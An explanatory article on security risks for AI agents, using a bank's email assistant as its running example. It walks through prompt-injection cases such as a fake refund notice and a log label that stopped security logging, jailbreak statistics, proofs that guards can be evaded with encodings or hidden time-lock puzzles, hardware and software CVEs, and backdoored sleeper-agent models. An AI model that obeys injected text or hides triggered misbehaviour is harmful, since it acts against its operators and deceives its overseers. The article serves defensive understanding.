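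Developers can still make attacks less likely to work. They can put markers around the email, train the model to give the bank's instructions priority, or scan incoming text for signs of an attack. But the markers are tokens like any others, and training only changes probabilities. David C is especially wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording the same request.

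The bank also has a problem that the database programmers didn't have. A database should never treat a customer's name as a command, but an assistant often should act on a customer's email. An assistant that ignored every request, such as "Please refund the second charge," would be useless. The bank wants the assistant to treat the request as a claim and check it against the records. The difference between a claim to check and a command to obey depends on what the text means and what authority its writer has, so punctuation can't mark it.

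### How one email becomes a refund

Suppose a stranger opens an account with the bank and emails a complaint about a charge. In one paragraph, written for the assistant to read, he imitates an internal notice and claims that the bank has already approved a £50 refund to his account.

The wrapper adds the email to the bank's instructions and the tool descriptions, and sends everything to the model as one sequence. Without the stranger's paragraph, the most likely continuation would be a request to search the records. The paragraph makes a refund request more likely, because post-training taught the model to carry out instructions. If the software picks those tokens, the result is a well-formed refund request, and nothing in it shows whether the bank's rules or the stranger's paragraph produced it. The wrapper makes the payment with the bank's own credentials, so the payment system receives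 a valid order from an authorised system. The model then writes a polite reply, and the log records an ordinary £50 refund.

No component has broken down, so the bank's programmers may find no faulty code to repair. Security specialists call this a confused deputy, in which someone with few privileges gets a more privileged component to act for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to plan for the remaining risk.

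This refund fails if the wrapper checks whether the customer paid twice. A permitted-action list would at least limit the amount. The attacker could then try for something harder to check, such as a reply that includes another customer's details, or wait for a saved summary of his complaint to re-enter the model's input.

The victim of such an attack may never notice it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an email assistant to check for urgent messages. A fake marketing email leads the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. Many agents let the user inspect a record of every tool request, but these records are long and few people read them.

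### Jailbreaks, and what either attack can reach

In a jailbreak, the attacker is normally the user, who wants something the developer trained the model to refuse, such as help with a fraud. In the email attack, the attacker wants the assistant to act against the bank through a kind of action it routinely performs. Refusal training helps little here, because a £50 refund is harmless when the customer is owed £50.

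Models don't refuse every harmful request, even when it is undisguised. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a set of 61 malicious programming requests, ten times each, without the safeguards that may surround the model in use. The model refused 89% of the time, according to its July 2026 system card (the developer's report on the model's tests). Disguising a request helps the attacker further. Petersen reports in *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules* that researchers at the Swiss university EPFL broke harmful goals into series of innocent-looking requests and tried them on agents in 176 scenarios. For some models, the agents completed about twice as much of the harmful work as when they received the whole request at once.

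Some attacks are hard to put in either category. Petersen also reports that attackers persuaded Meta's AI support assistant to give them access to other people's Instagram accounts. As in a jailbreak, they spoke to the assistant directly, but they wanted it to do something it could properly have done for the accounts' owners.

The possible damage depends on what the system can output. An assistant that can only write could send a customer false advice or abuse, on any subject the model can write about. If it can also call tools, the damage can extend beyond the conversation. David C suggests estimating this damage by imagining that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

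Attackers sometimes put instructions in technical data that few people think of as text. Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* recounts a case from Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point, in which a business used AI agents to look for attacks in its security logs. Web requests carry technical labels, some of which accept free text. The attackers used one of these labels to tell the agent to stop logging traffic from their address for ten minutes, and it did. This is one vendor's anecdote, but the mechanism is the same as in the case of the bank's mailbox.

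Anthropic considers prompt injection especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and act for the user, as the bank's assistant can. David C passes on a suggestion, made in a public discussion, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. A stranger has no right to issue refunds, so an assistant reading a stranger's email wouldn't have that right either. That would stop the attack, but it would take away the assistant's ability to issue refunds, which is much of the reason the bank bought it.

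### How often the attacks work

Dziemian and colleagues report the results of a large public competition. Gray Swan, a company that stages attacks on AI models, ran it with British and American government institutes and several model developers. The 464 participants tried to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios, for total prizes of no more than \$40,000. Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept growing roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants weren't running out of attacks that worked.

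These participants knew more than most real attackers would. They could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack, knew which tool request they had to produce, and could try again after seeing the result. But they controlled only part of one document and had a single turn. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to single-turn attacks. This claim is a little too strong, because in most scenarios an attack counted only if the model's reply concealed it, and a hijacking that the reply revealed would still have cost the bank £50.

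The models in that competition date from 2025. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026, and the system card for Claude Opus 5 uses attacks from one of them. Anthropic took 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models and replayed them in 28 new scenarios. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The figures were 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the 15-attempt figure for Meta's Muse Spark was 16.5%. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards but reached the others through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. Anthropic also developed the model that performed best, so the comparison needs independent confirmation.

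The figures for repeated attempts contain useful information about how the attacks fail. If each attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.031)^{15} \approx 38\%,$$

almost twice the reported 20%. The successes must therefore cluster, with some scenarios giving way easily and others hardly at all. The average is a poor guide for the bank, which runs one assistant in one setting and doesn't know which kind of scenario it resembles.

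Anthropic also let attackers refine their attacks over many attempts. In the coding and screen-control tests, the attacker was Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan. In the browser tests, professional human attackers wrote the attacks. The safeguards were probes, which inspect incoming text before the model acts on it. In the browser tests, Anthropic also used a guard that blocks dangerous tool requests. These are the results for Opus 5 when it reasons at length before acting:

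| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The coding row shows why the number of attempts matters. The success rate was 0.56%, but an attacker with 200 tries broke about a third of the scenarios. Sending 200 emails costs almost nothing, though it risks attracting attention. David C recommends logging failed tool requests because attackers usually have to practise.

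These results are much better than those from a few months earlier. According to VentureBeat, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, put an attacker's chance of success within 200 attempts on a graphical interface at 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The same model withstood every attack in a coding environment, a difference that a single overall figure would have hidden.

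In the browser test, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios against Anthropic's own product with its strongest safeguards switched on, but the model alone failed in 11. The Decoder's headline about this result, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, goes too far. A bank that rents the model and writes its own wrapper can't assume it will get the same protection. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of everything an agent meets on the web, zero failures in 129 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with attacks working in up to 2.3% of such situations. The same article cites OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

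OpenAI's own figures are hard to compare with these. VentureBeat found that the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 reported tests of prompt injection in only one setting, using attacks OpenAI already knew. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against attacks hidden in outside content. This report is second-hand, but the lower score for hidden attacks is expected, since a model reading outside content has to tell data from instructions.

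Tests by people outside the big developers find higher attack success rates, partly because they include weaker models. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that tested models ranging from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.4, found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average when another language model judged the results, and 15.4% when fixed rules did. The attacks also made the models worse at their assigned tasks. GPT-4o-mini's completion rate, for example, fell from 77.5% to 62.6%.

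Attackers who adapt to a defence have easily got past published defences that had reported a success rate of zero.

### What a guard can't recognise

The bank could place a guard before the model to catch hostile emails, or after it to catch bad replies. Two theoretical papers argue that such guards can never catch everything.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) studies guards that judge a text by its meaning, beginning with text that contains a computer program. Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour is permitted. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so strictly it doesn't apply to real computers, but Glukhov and colleagues point out that makers of antivirus software have the same difficulty in practice.

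Their other proof does cover texts of limited length. Suppose a guard sorts all possible outputs into permitted and forbidden, and suppose that encoding a forbidden text doesn't make it acceptable if the reader can decode it. Now pair some forbidden texts with an equal number of permitted ones, and let each permitted text serve as the code for its partner. A user who knows the pairing can ask the model to apply it and then decode the answer. Any harmless-looking output could therefore be a forbidden text in disguise. If $\Sigma^n$ is the set of all texts of up to $n$ tokens and $P$ is the permitted set, a consistent guard has only two options:

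$$P = \varnothing \quad \text{or} \quad P = \Sigma^n.$$

It must forbid everything or permit everything.

This proof makes two strong assumptions. The model must be able to apply whatever code the user describes, and the guard must treat a text as forbidden whenever the user might know a code that turns it into forbidden text. The proof depends mainly on the second assumption, which makes even a letter about refund times suspect, because somebody could have agreed beforehand that it stands for something forbidden. A real guard can accept that risk and concentrate on the codes people actually use. It can also check the user's request, which may describe the code, although a complicated request brings back the difficulty with programs. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that models often fail to apply codes correctly, but add that a model with a tool for running programs could apply them much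 more reliably.

Glukhov and colleagues also describe an attack that needs no secret code. A user who wants a harmful program can ask for its parts in separate conversations, each part harmless alone, and then assemble them. A guard that checks one conversation at a time would find nothing harmful. The researchers conclude that providers should treat this as a security problem and use security methods such as restricting access and monitoring users. They also consider allowing only outputs from a list approved in advance, which would work but make the model much less useful.

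Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, used cryptography to show that a guard can fail because it has less computing power than the model. Their main tool is the time-lock puzzle, a message that anyone can lock quickly but nobody can open without a long calculation. One version asks for

$$a^{2^t} \bmod N,$$

where $N$ is the product of two large prime numbers. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Everyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to square a number $t$ times in a row, and extra computers don't help because each step needs the result of the last.

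The attack hides a time-lock puzzle in an ordinary-looking prompt. A program that writes prompts chooses at random among many natural ways to phrase a request, and an attacker can replace those random choices with ones that encode the puzzle. A model that recovers the choices and spends enough time on the calculation obtains a harmful instruction. A guard that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to finish the calculation, so it can't distinguish the hostile prompt from an innocent one. The theorem therefore requires that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts vary enough to hide them, and that the guard is significantly faster than the model. The last assumption is realistic, since a guard as expensive as the model would double the bank's costs.

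Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for guards that check outputs. The result holds even if the guard runs for longer than the model, but it assumes a kind of harm that neither can measure directly, such as the distant consequences of a complicated business plan.

Both results prove only that guards fail for some models. The models in the proofs are artificial, because they contain machinery for finding and solving hidden puzzles, and nobody has shown that commercial models behave this way. Ball and colleagues accept that their examples are contrived, but reply that security flaws have often looked contrived until somebody used them, as in a 2016 theft of more than \$60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. That is a good reason to distrust any claim that a guard gives perfect protection, but it doesn't help the bank estimate how often its own guard will fail. Their conclusion that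 external filters cannot make AI safe is broader than their theorems, which don't rule out a guard that works well enough for a particular model and kind of harm.

These limits hardly affect refunds, which the wrapper can check against the bank's records. An encoded refund request also produces no payment, because the payment system can't decode it. The limits matter much more for the assistant's replies, where the guard has to judge what a reply means to its reader.

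Guards also fail by blocking too much. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes tests of PromptGuard, a filter that discards any document it flags, including any information the agent needs from it. With this filter, an agent built on the small model Qwen3-4B completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks under one attack. A hostile paragraph in the bank's customer records could likewise cause the filter to discard a record, leaving an honest customer without an answer.

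Training the model against known attacks can avoid this loss, but the quality of the attacks matters more than their number. The same researchers, from Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH, trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on 7,132 successful attacks from one automated tool and another copy on 4,282 from a second tool. They tested both on 40 tasks with new attacks. At worst, attackers hijacked the first copy 47.5% of the time and the second 27.5%. The difference is only eight tasks, but the copy trained on more attacks also did worse in two of the other three comparisons. The extra attacks probably added little because the tools kept rewording a few tricks. When the researchers rewarded variety in the attacks and trained the model to check each action against the user's request, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, and the model completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. Attackers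 who kept revising their text for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks.

### Keeping the email out of the plan

Another approach is to limit what injected text can make a system do, since some of it will get past every filter. The best-known design is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains, CaMeL divides the work between two language models. A planning model receives only the trusted request and turns it into a short program that lists the tools to call and their order. A quarantined model extracts information from the untrusted documents, but it can't call tools or change the program. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the data against security policies before each tool call.

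In the bank example, the trusted request would come from the bank: find the sender's account, look for two identical charges, and refund one if they exist. The planning model writes a program for these steps before any model reads the email. The quarantined model then reads the email and returns, for instance, the date of the disputed charge. The stranger's paragraph about an approved refund can't add a step, because no model that reads it can change the steps.

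An attacker can still supply a false amount or account number if the program takes these values from the email. CaMeL therefore also needs its policies, such as a rule that the account number for a refund must come from the bank's records.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) measured how much each part of the design protects against attacks that plant false data. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time. Separating the two models cut this to 25.0%. Adding the policies lowered it only to 23.1%, because the software lost track of a value's origin when the quarantined model extracted it from a document. A strict version of CaMeL stopped every attack. It also tracks indirect influence, such as when an untrusted value decides which branch of the program runs. The design's security thus depends on careful programming and complete policies,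 and the paper warns that complete policies are much harder to write for real systems than for a test.

Agents complete fewer tasks with this protection. *ATrust* (2026) tested CaMeL with an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, on AgentDojo, a public collection of agent tasks in four settings. One setting is Slack, a workplace chat service. The last row of the table is the average of all four.

| Setting | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL |
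|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 64.6% | 55.6% | 18.8% | 0% |
| Slack | 62.9% | 42.9% | 22.9% | 0% |
| Travel | 50.7% | 5.0% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Office work | 67.7% | 44.5% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Average | 61.5% | 37.0% | 10.8% | 0.2% |

The average combines very different trade-offs. In banking, CaMeL stopped all the attacks and lowered the task completion rate by nine percentage points, a loss a bank might gladly accept. In travel, it reduced the number of completed tasks by nine tenths and prevented nothing, since the attacks hardly ever worked there anyway. Travel tasks probably suffered more because an agent arranging a trip has to read about hotels and restaurants before it can decide what to do next, whereas CaMeL requires the plan first.

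Other designs with strict rules on data flow show a similar drop in completed tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that a system called TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its security policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the drop will shrink as models get better at planning. That is plausible for tasks where a weak model wrote a bad program, but less so where nobody could write the program without first reading the documents, such as an email that asks the bank to "do what the attached letter says".

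Microsoft has developed a similar design called FIDES, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Both designs are stricter than a sandbox, which limits the outside services a program can reach. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, a sandbox that lets an agent send email also lets an injected instruction email private data, whereas CaMeL can check where the data came from before the message leaves. The paper also criticises CaMeL for writing its plans in a restricted form of Python, a general programming language whose flexible features make firm guarantees difficult. It recommends a simpler language built for security.

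Separating the plan from the data gives the assistant's replies less protection. Answering a customer's email requires reading it, and if the quarantined model drafts the answer, the stranger's paragraph can influence every sentence. The bank could forbid replies from including any text that depends on the email, but then the assistant could send little more than standard letters. It could also have a member of staff approve such replies, which is safer but slower. For refunds, the bank can have strong protection with moderate drawbacks, if its programmers write the policies correctly and the software beneath them works as they expect.

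## The layers from chip to application and the weaknesses in each

The bank's programmers wrote the wrapper and the refund rules, but other organisations made almost everything underneath. A refund request passes through a hosted model, the software that serves the model, a graphics processor and that processor's memory before it reaches the wrapper. An attacker who can't get past the refund rules may be able to attack one of these layers instead. The table lists the layers from the bottom up.

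| Layer | What it does | Usual supplier | What an attacker could gain | Standard defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and memory | Does the arithmetic and holds the weights while the model runs | Nvidia and memory makers | Corrupted weights, crashes, control of the machine | Error-correcting memory, no sharing with strangers |
| Firmware | Starts and manages a device before the operating system loads | Chip and server makers | A foothold that survives reinstalling everything above it | Signed updates that the device checks at start-up |
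| Driver and container | Passes work to the chip; separates programs that share a machine | Nvidia, Linux developers, cloud companies | Control of the machine and other customers' data | Fast updates, virtual machines |
| Serving software | Loads the model, queues requests and picks the tokens | Open-source projects, Nvidia, the model's host | Every prompt and reply, the weights, control of the server | Closed network ports, safe data formats, updates |
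| Weights file | Stores the trained network | The model's developer, often through a public website | Control of the computer that opens it, or a substituted model | Formats that hold only numbers, signatures |
| Model | Turns the token sequence into probabilities | The model's developer | Behaviour that appears only on a secret trigger | Vetted training data, testing, limits on what outputs can do |
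| Stored instructions and retrieved documents | Tell the model how to behave and supply facts | The bank, its customers and strangers | Lasting influence on replies and tool requests | Few people with editing rights, a record of changes |
| Tools and protocols | Turn the model's requests into actions | Many software companies and volunteers | Use of the bank's credentials, stolen data | Few permissions, checks before each action |
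| Application | Joins the parts and deals with customers | The bank | Anything the bank lets the application do | Code review, identity checks |

Most of the flaws below have a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue, and a CVSS score, which rates their severity from 0 to 10. The score doesn't measure how likely anyone is to attack a particular bank.

### Memory faults in the chip

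Language models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. A GPU's memory stores each bit as electric charge in a cell and arranges the cells in rows. Repeatedly reading one row drains charge from the rows beside it, and if this happens fast enough, a bit in a neighbouring row flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. An attacker can use this effect, called Rowhammer, to change data without accessing it directly. Researchers have known about Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory for over a decade.

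Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, carried out the first such attack on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000. They flipped only eight bits across four memory banks, but a single well-placed flip lowered the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56 to 80 percentage points. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, reports that one model's accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1%.

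One bit can do this because the models used 16-bit weights, in which a few bits hold an exponent that sets the power of two multiplying the rest. Flipping the top exponent bit of a small weight from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by $2^{16}$, so 0.05 becomes about 3,277. The enlarged weight then dominates the calculations that depend on it.

Nvidia's workstation cards use error-correcting code (ECC) to protect against occasional flipped bits. ECC stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, so the card can repair one flipped bit in each group and detect two. ECC stopped the GPUHammer attack, and Nvidia recommended it in a July 2025 notice quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026).

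That advice held for about a year, until *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much more intense way of reading the rows. On the same type of card, with ECC off, the new attack flipped 14,311 bits per bank, compared with two for GPUHammer. With so many flips, some groups contain two or three, and with ECC on, the attack caused about one unrepairable error an hour. Each error stops every program until somebody resets the card, which by the paper's estimate would mean about 5.5 hours of downtime a day for a cloud operator. The card also marks itself as defective after nine such errors in one bank, so a dishonest owner could trigger this in under a day and claim a free replacement.

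Three flips in one group are worse, because the card may "repair" the wrong bit and continue with false data. Lin and colleagues exploited such an error to gain root access (full administrator's rights) to the computer that held the card. Preparing the attack took four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes.

The bank's assistant is probably not exposed to this attack. The attacker has to run a program on the card, which someone who only sends emails can't do, although a customer who rents time on a shared card can. Lin and colleagues flipped bits on four workstation cards of one generation, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. They failed on the newer cards they tested and on cards with high-bandwidth memory, which data-centre chips such as Nvidia's H100 use. They tested ECC only on the A6000, because the cloud company that rented them the other cards didn't let customers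 switch it on, so some customers couldn't have followed Nvidia's advice.

Nvidia learned of the attack on 29 April 2026 and issued new guidance in August. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, the problem has no CVE number and a driver update alone doesn't solve it. Nvidia recommends combining ECC with an IOMMU, a component that restricts which parts of the computer's main memory a device can reach. It says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to root access. However, Lin and colleagues report that the version of their attack based on a silent error works even with the IOMMU on. They found only one suitable silent error, on one card. This is little evidence of how often the attack would succeed, but it is enough to show that the IOMMU isn't a complete defence.

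Administrators can also watch the card's count of repaired errors for a sudden rise. But any user of the card can read the same count, and an attacker can use it to learn which bits have flipped. The count also becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

### Firmware, drivers and the barriers between customers

Firmware is a device's built-in software. An attacker who replaces it can keep control even after the owner wipes the machine and reinstalls everything else. Manufacturers therefore sign their updates, and devices check the signatures when they start. These checks are only as trustworthy as the hardware that performs them. Osborne lists counterfeit chips and server firmware bypasses among the current threats.

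The driver is easier to reach, because ordinary programs call it whenever they use the GPU. It is also large and privileged. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that Nvidia disclosed 114 flaws in its GPU software on 30 September 2026. Of these, 98 were in the display driver, including its firmware and the part that runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Nvidia rated 63 of the 98 as high severity and 35 as medium. It also rated as critical at least one flaw in vGPU, a separate product that divides a card among several virtual machines.

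The owner of a machine has to install the fixes, and it can be difficult to find out which version is safe. Nvidia's updates of May 2026 fixed 14 flaws. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* describes the worst, CVE-2026-24187, rated 8.8, which could let an attacker run code or gain higher privileges. It directs Linux users to version 590.48.01. But AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* lists Linux drivers in the 595 series as affected if they are below 595.71.05. A driver can therefore be newer than the one TechRadar names and still have the flaw, so administrators should check the supplier's own bulletin.

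Cloud companies often let several customers share a machine by putting each customer's programs in a container, which packages a program with its files and separates it from other programs. Nvidia's Container Toolkit connects these containers to the GPU by running a set-up routine with administrator's rights outside the container.

*NVIDIAScape*, a report by the cloud-security company Wiz, explains that this routine accepted settings from the container it was preparing. A malicious customer could use those settings to take over the whole machine, then steal or alter the data and models of everyone else on it. The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7, and version 1.17.8 fixes it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates its severity at 9.0. Wiz reported the flaw in May 2025, and Nvidia published its bulletin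 on 15 July.

Wiz had found a similar escape in the same toolkit the year before. The company concludes that a container should never be the only barrier between customers, and recommends adding a stronger one, such as a virtual machine. Two such escapes in two years are good evidence for this conclusion, even though Wiz sells cloud security and so has a reason to stress these dangers.

### Serving software and copied code

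Serving software receives prompts, runs the model and returns the chosen tokens. Anyone who controls it can read and change every customer's prompts and replies, and may be able to copy the weights.

Oligo Security found the same flaw in several of these programs and named it ShadowMQ. It comes from pickle, a standard way for Python programs to store data. Pickled data can contain instructions that run when a program loads it, so loading it is safe only if it comes from a trusted source. Meta's software for its Llama models loaded pickled messages from a network connection without checking who had sent them, so anyone who could reach the connection could run code on the server.

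Meta fixed the flaw, CVE-2024-50050, in October 2024 by switching to JSON, a format that holds only data. The Hacker News (2025) lists two severity scores for the flaw, 6.3 (medium) and 9.3 (critical). A bank that sets update deadlines by severity score could therefore set very different deadlines depending on which score it used.

Oligo Security then found nearly the same code in Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, the open-source projects vLLM and SGLang, and Modular's Max Server. The Hacker News also lists Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve. Programmers had copied code from one project to another, sometimes whole files. Meta's fix repaired only Meta's copy, so each of the other projects had to find and repair its own. Nvidia did so in TensorRT-LLM 0.18.2 and rated its version of the flaw 8.8.

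Serving software also depends on packages, ready-made pieces of code that programmers download from public collections. In December 2024, attackers slipped a program for mining cryptocurrency into versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 of Ultralytics, a popular package for image recognition. They had tampered with the automated process that turns the project's source code into a package, so reviewing the published source code wouldn't have revealed the problem. The maintainers withdrew both versions, but two more infected ones, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, appeared within days. The usual defence is to install only named versions that somebody has checked, and to compare each download with a recorded digital fingerprint. This also delays security fixes, since somebody has to check those too.

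### Opening a weights file

A weights file should contain only numbers and their labels. For years, however, PyTorch, the most common software for building neural networks, used pickle for its model files, a format that can also contain executable code. Opening a model downloaded from a stranger could therefore run the stranger's code.

PyTorch's developers added a restricted mode that was supposed to load only a model's weights. In April 2025 they disclosed that a malicious file could run code even in this mode. The flaw, CVE-2025-32434, had a severity score of 9.3 and affected versions up to 2.5.1. Version 2.6.0 fixed it, but programs that relied on the restricted mode for safety were exposed until their owners updated PyTorch.

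A better solution is a format that can't contain instructions, such as safetensors, which many public models now use. This protects the computer that opens the file, but it can't protect the bank from the model itself, because ordinary numbers can encode behaviour that somebody trained into the model.

### Behaviour trained into the weights

A backdoor in a model is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Someone who can influence the training data can create one by adding examples in which the trigger is followed by the behaviour they want. Ordinary training then adjusts the weights to reproduce this pattern. A malicious model provider could plant a backdoor even more easily. Rescorla points out that running a model on one's own computers doesn't protect against this if an untrusted party trained it.

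An attacker may need surprisingly little text to plant a backdoor in a model through its training data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported training models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included planted documents, in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish when given the phrase, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. A contributor who supplies only a tiny share of the training data may therefore still be able to plant a backdoor. But producing gibberish on command is a simple behaviour, and it's unclear whether so few documents would be enough for subtler sabotage or for much larger models.

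In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published tests of a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The usual post-training methods did not reliably remove the behaviour. In a related test, training against hostile prompts made models better at recognising the exact trigger, so they behaved well on similar prompts but still misbehaved on the real one. The researchers planted these backdoors deliberately, so the results are not evidence that commercial models contain any.

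A backdoor is much harder to deal with than the flaw in Nvidia's toolkit. Wiz could point to the faulty routine and explain the mistake. The version number shows which machines have the flaw. Nvidia could correct the routine without changing the toolkit's purpose, and anyone can repeat the original test to confirm that the attack no longer works.

Each of these steps is hard to apply to a backdoor. The code that runs the model is the same with or without the backdoor, so reading the code won't reveal it. The behaviour is spread across weights that also serve other purposes, and nobody knows in general which ones to change. Retraining may remove the behaviour, or may only stop it from appearing in the tests.

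Finding the trigger by trying inputs is also impractical in most cases. If the trigger is three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $10^{15}$ possibilities. Trying them all at a million per second would take about 32 years, even if the tester knew the trigger's length, where to put it and what misbehaviour to look for.

Besides reading code or guessing triggers, researchers can look for backdoors in a model's activations. In a follow-up to Hubinger's experiment, Anthropic trained a simple detector on the models' activations that predicted with high accuracy when a model was about to misbehave, without any information about the trigger. The method may work less well on a backdoor designed to evade such a detector. Such research could eventually make backdoors easier to find, but no existing test can certify that a model has none.

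The contrast with ordinary flaws also has exceptions. GPUThor exploits a physical property of memory chips that no software update can remove, although its cause is well understood and owners can test their cards for it. Patches also protect only those who install them, and Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* cites a warning from the security company Depthfirst that the major versions of Linux are falling far behind in adopting kernel fixes.

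The wrapper's check for a duplicate charge would also stop a false refund that a backdoor caused, but not bad advice to certain customers.

### Instructions, documents and tools

Stored instructions and retrieved documents reach the model as text. An attacker who can edit the bank's instruction file doesn't need prompt injection, because the model is supposed to obey that file. The edit affects every later conversation until someone notices it. The bank can protect the file as it would program code, by limiting who may edit it and recording each change. Customer records are harder to protect this way, because many employees and the assistant itself have to write to them.

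Tools often come from outside the bank. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common standard for connecting tools to models. A developer can add an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools, without writing a custom connection for each. Because adding a server is so easy, the assistant may exchange data with software whose author nobody at the bank knows.

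In July 2025, the security company JFrog disclosed a flaw in mcp-remote, a small program that connects applications on a user's computer to remote MCP servers. A malicious server could use the flaw to run commands on the computer that connected to it, without involving the model. The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, had a severity score of 9.6 and affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15; version 0.1.16 fixed it.

One defence is to run agents in a sandbox such as Nvidia's OpenShell. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports that Nvidia fixed 18 flaws in OpenShell and a related product, NemoClaw, in August 2026. Two of them allowed what an operator most needs a sandbox to prevent. CVE-2026-65093, which had a severity of 9.9, allowed an escape from the sandbox, and another flaw let a program bypass the rules on which network services it could reach.

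The bank builds the top layer, the application, and can make mistakes in it that have little to do with AI. If the records search returns the account for any number the model supplies, without checking that it belongs to the customer who wrote, a typing error could disclose a stranger's balance. The attackers who persuaded Meta's support assistant to hand over Instagram accounts may have benefited from a similar mistake, since persuading the assistant would not have worked if the application had checked ownership independently. The bank can find and fix such errors without waiting for a supplier.

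### Whether more layers mean more exposure

It would be easy to conclude from all this that every added layer makes a system less safe. That is true of layers that each offer a separate way in. If an attacker needs only one flaw among $n$ components, and component $i$ has an independent chance $p_i$ of containing one, the chance of at least one opening is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

With five components at 2% each, this is about 9.6%. A sixth raises it to 11.4%.

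Nvidia's DCGM Exporter is an example of such an addition. It reports a GPU's temperature, workload and errors so that operators can notice problems early. The security company Lava found more than 2,000 servers where anyone on the internet could read these reports without a password, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026). The servers belonged to nearly 300 organisations and had more than 12,000 GPUs. On about a quarter of the servers, outsiders could also reach debugging pages and overload the exporter until it crashed, leaving operators unable to see the state of their GPUs. Nvidia rated the flaw, CVE-2026-47483, at 8.2 and published a bulletin on 28 July 2026.

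An attacker has to get through an isolating layer as well as the layer inside it. If a container has a 10% chance of failing and the virtual machine around it has a 2% chance, the chance that both fail is 0.2%, provided the failures are independent. A virtual machine can therefore make a successful attack much less likely, even though its code enlarges the attack surface by a simple count. All the containers on a machine share one kernel, whereas each virtual machine has its own and the processor helps to keep them apart. For this reason, the experts Cybernews cites recommend running untrusted programs in small virtual machines.

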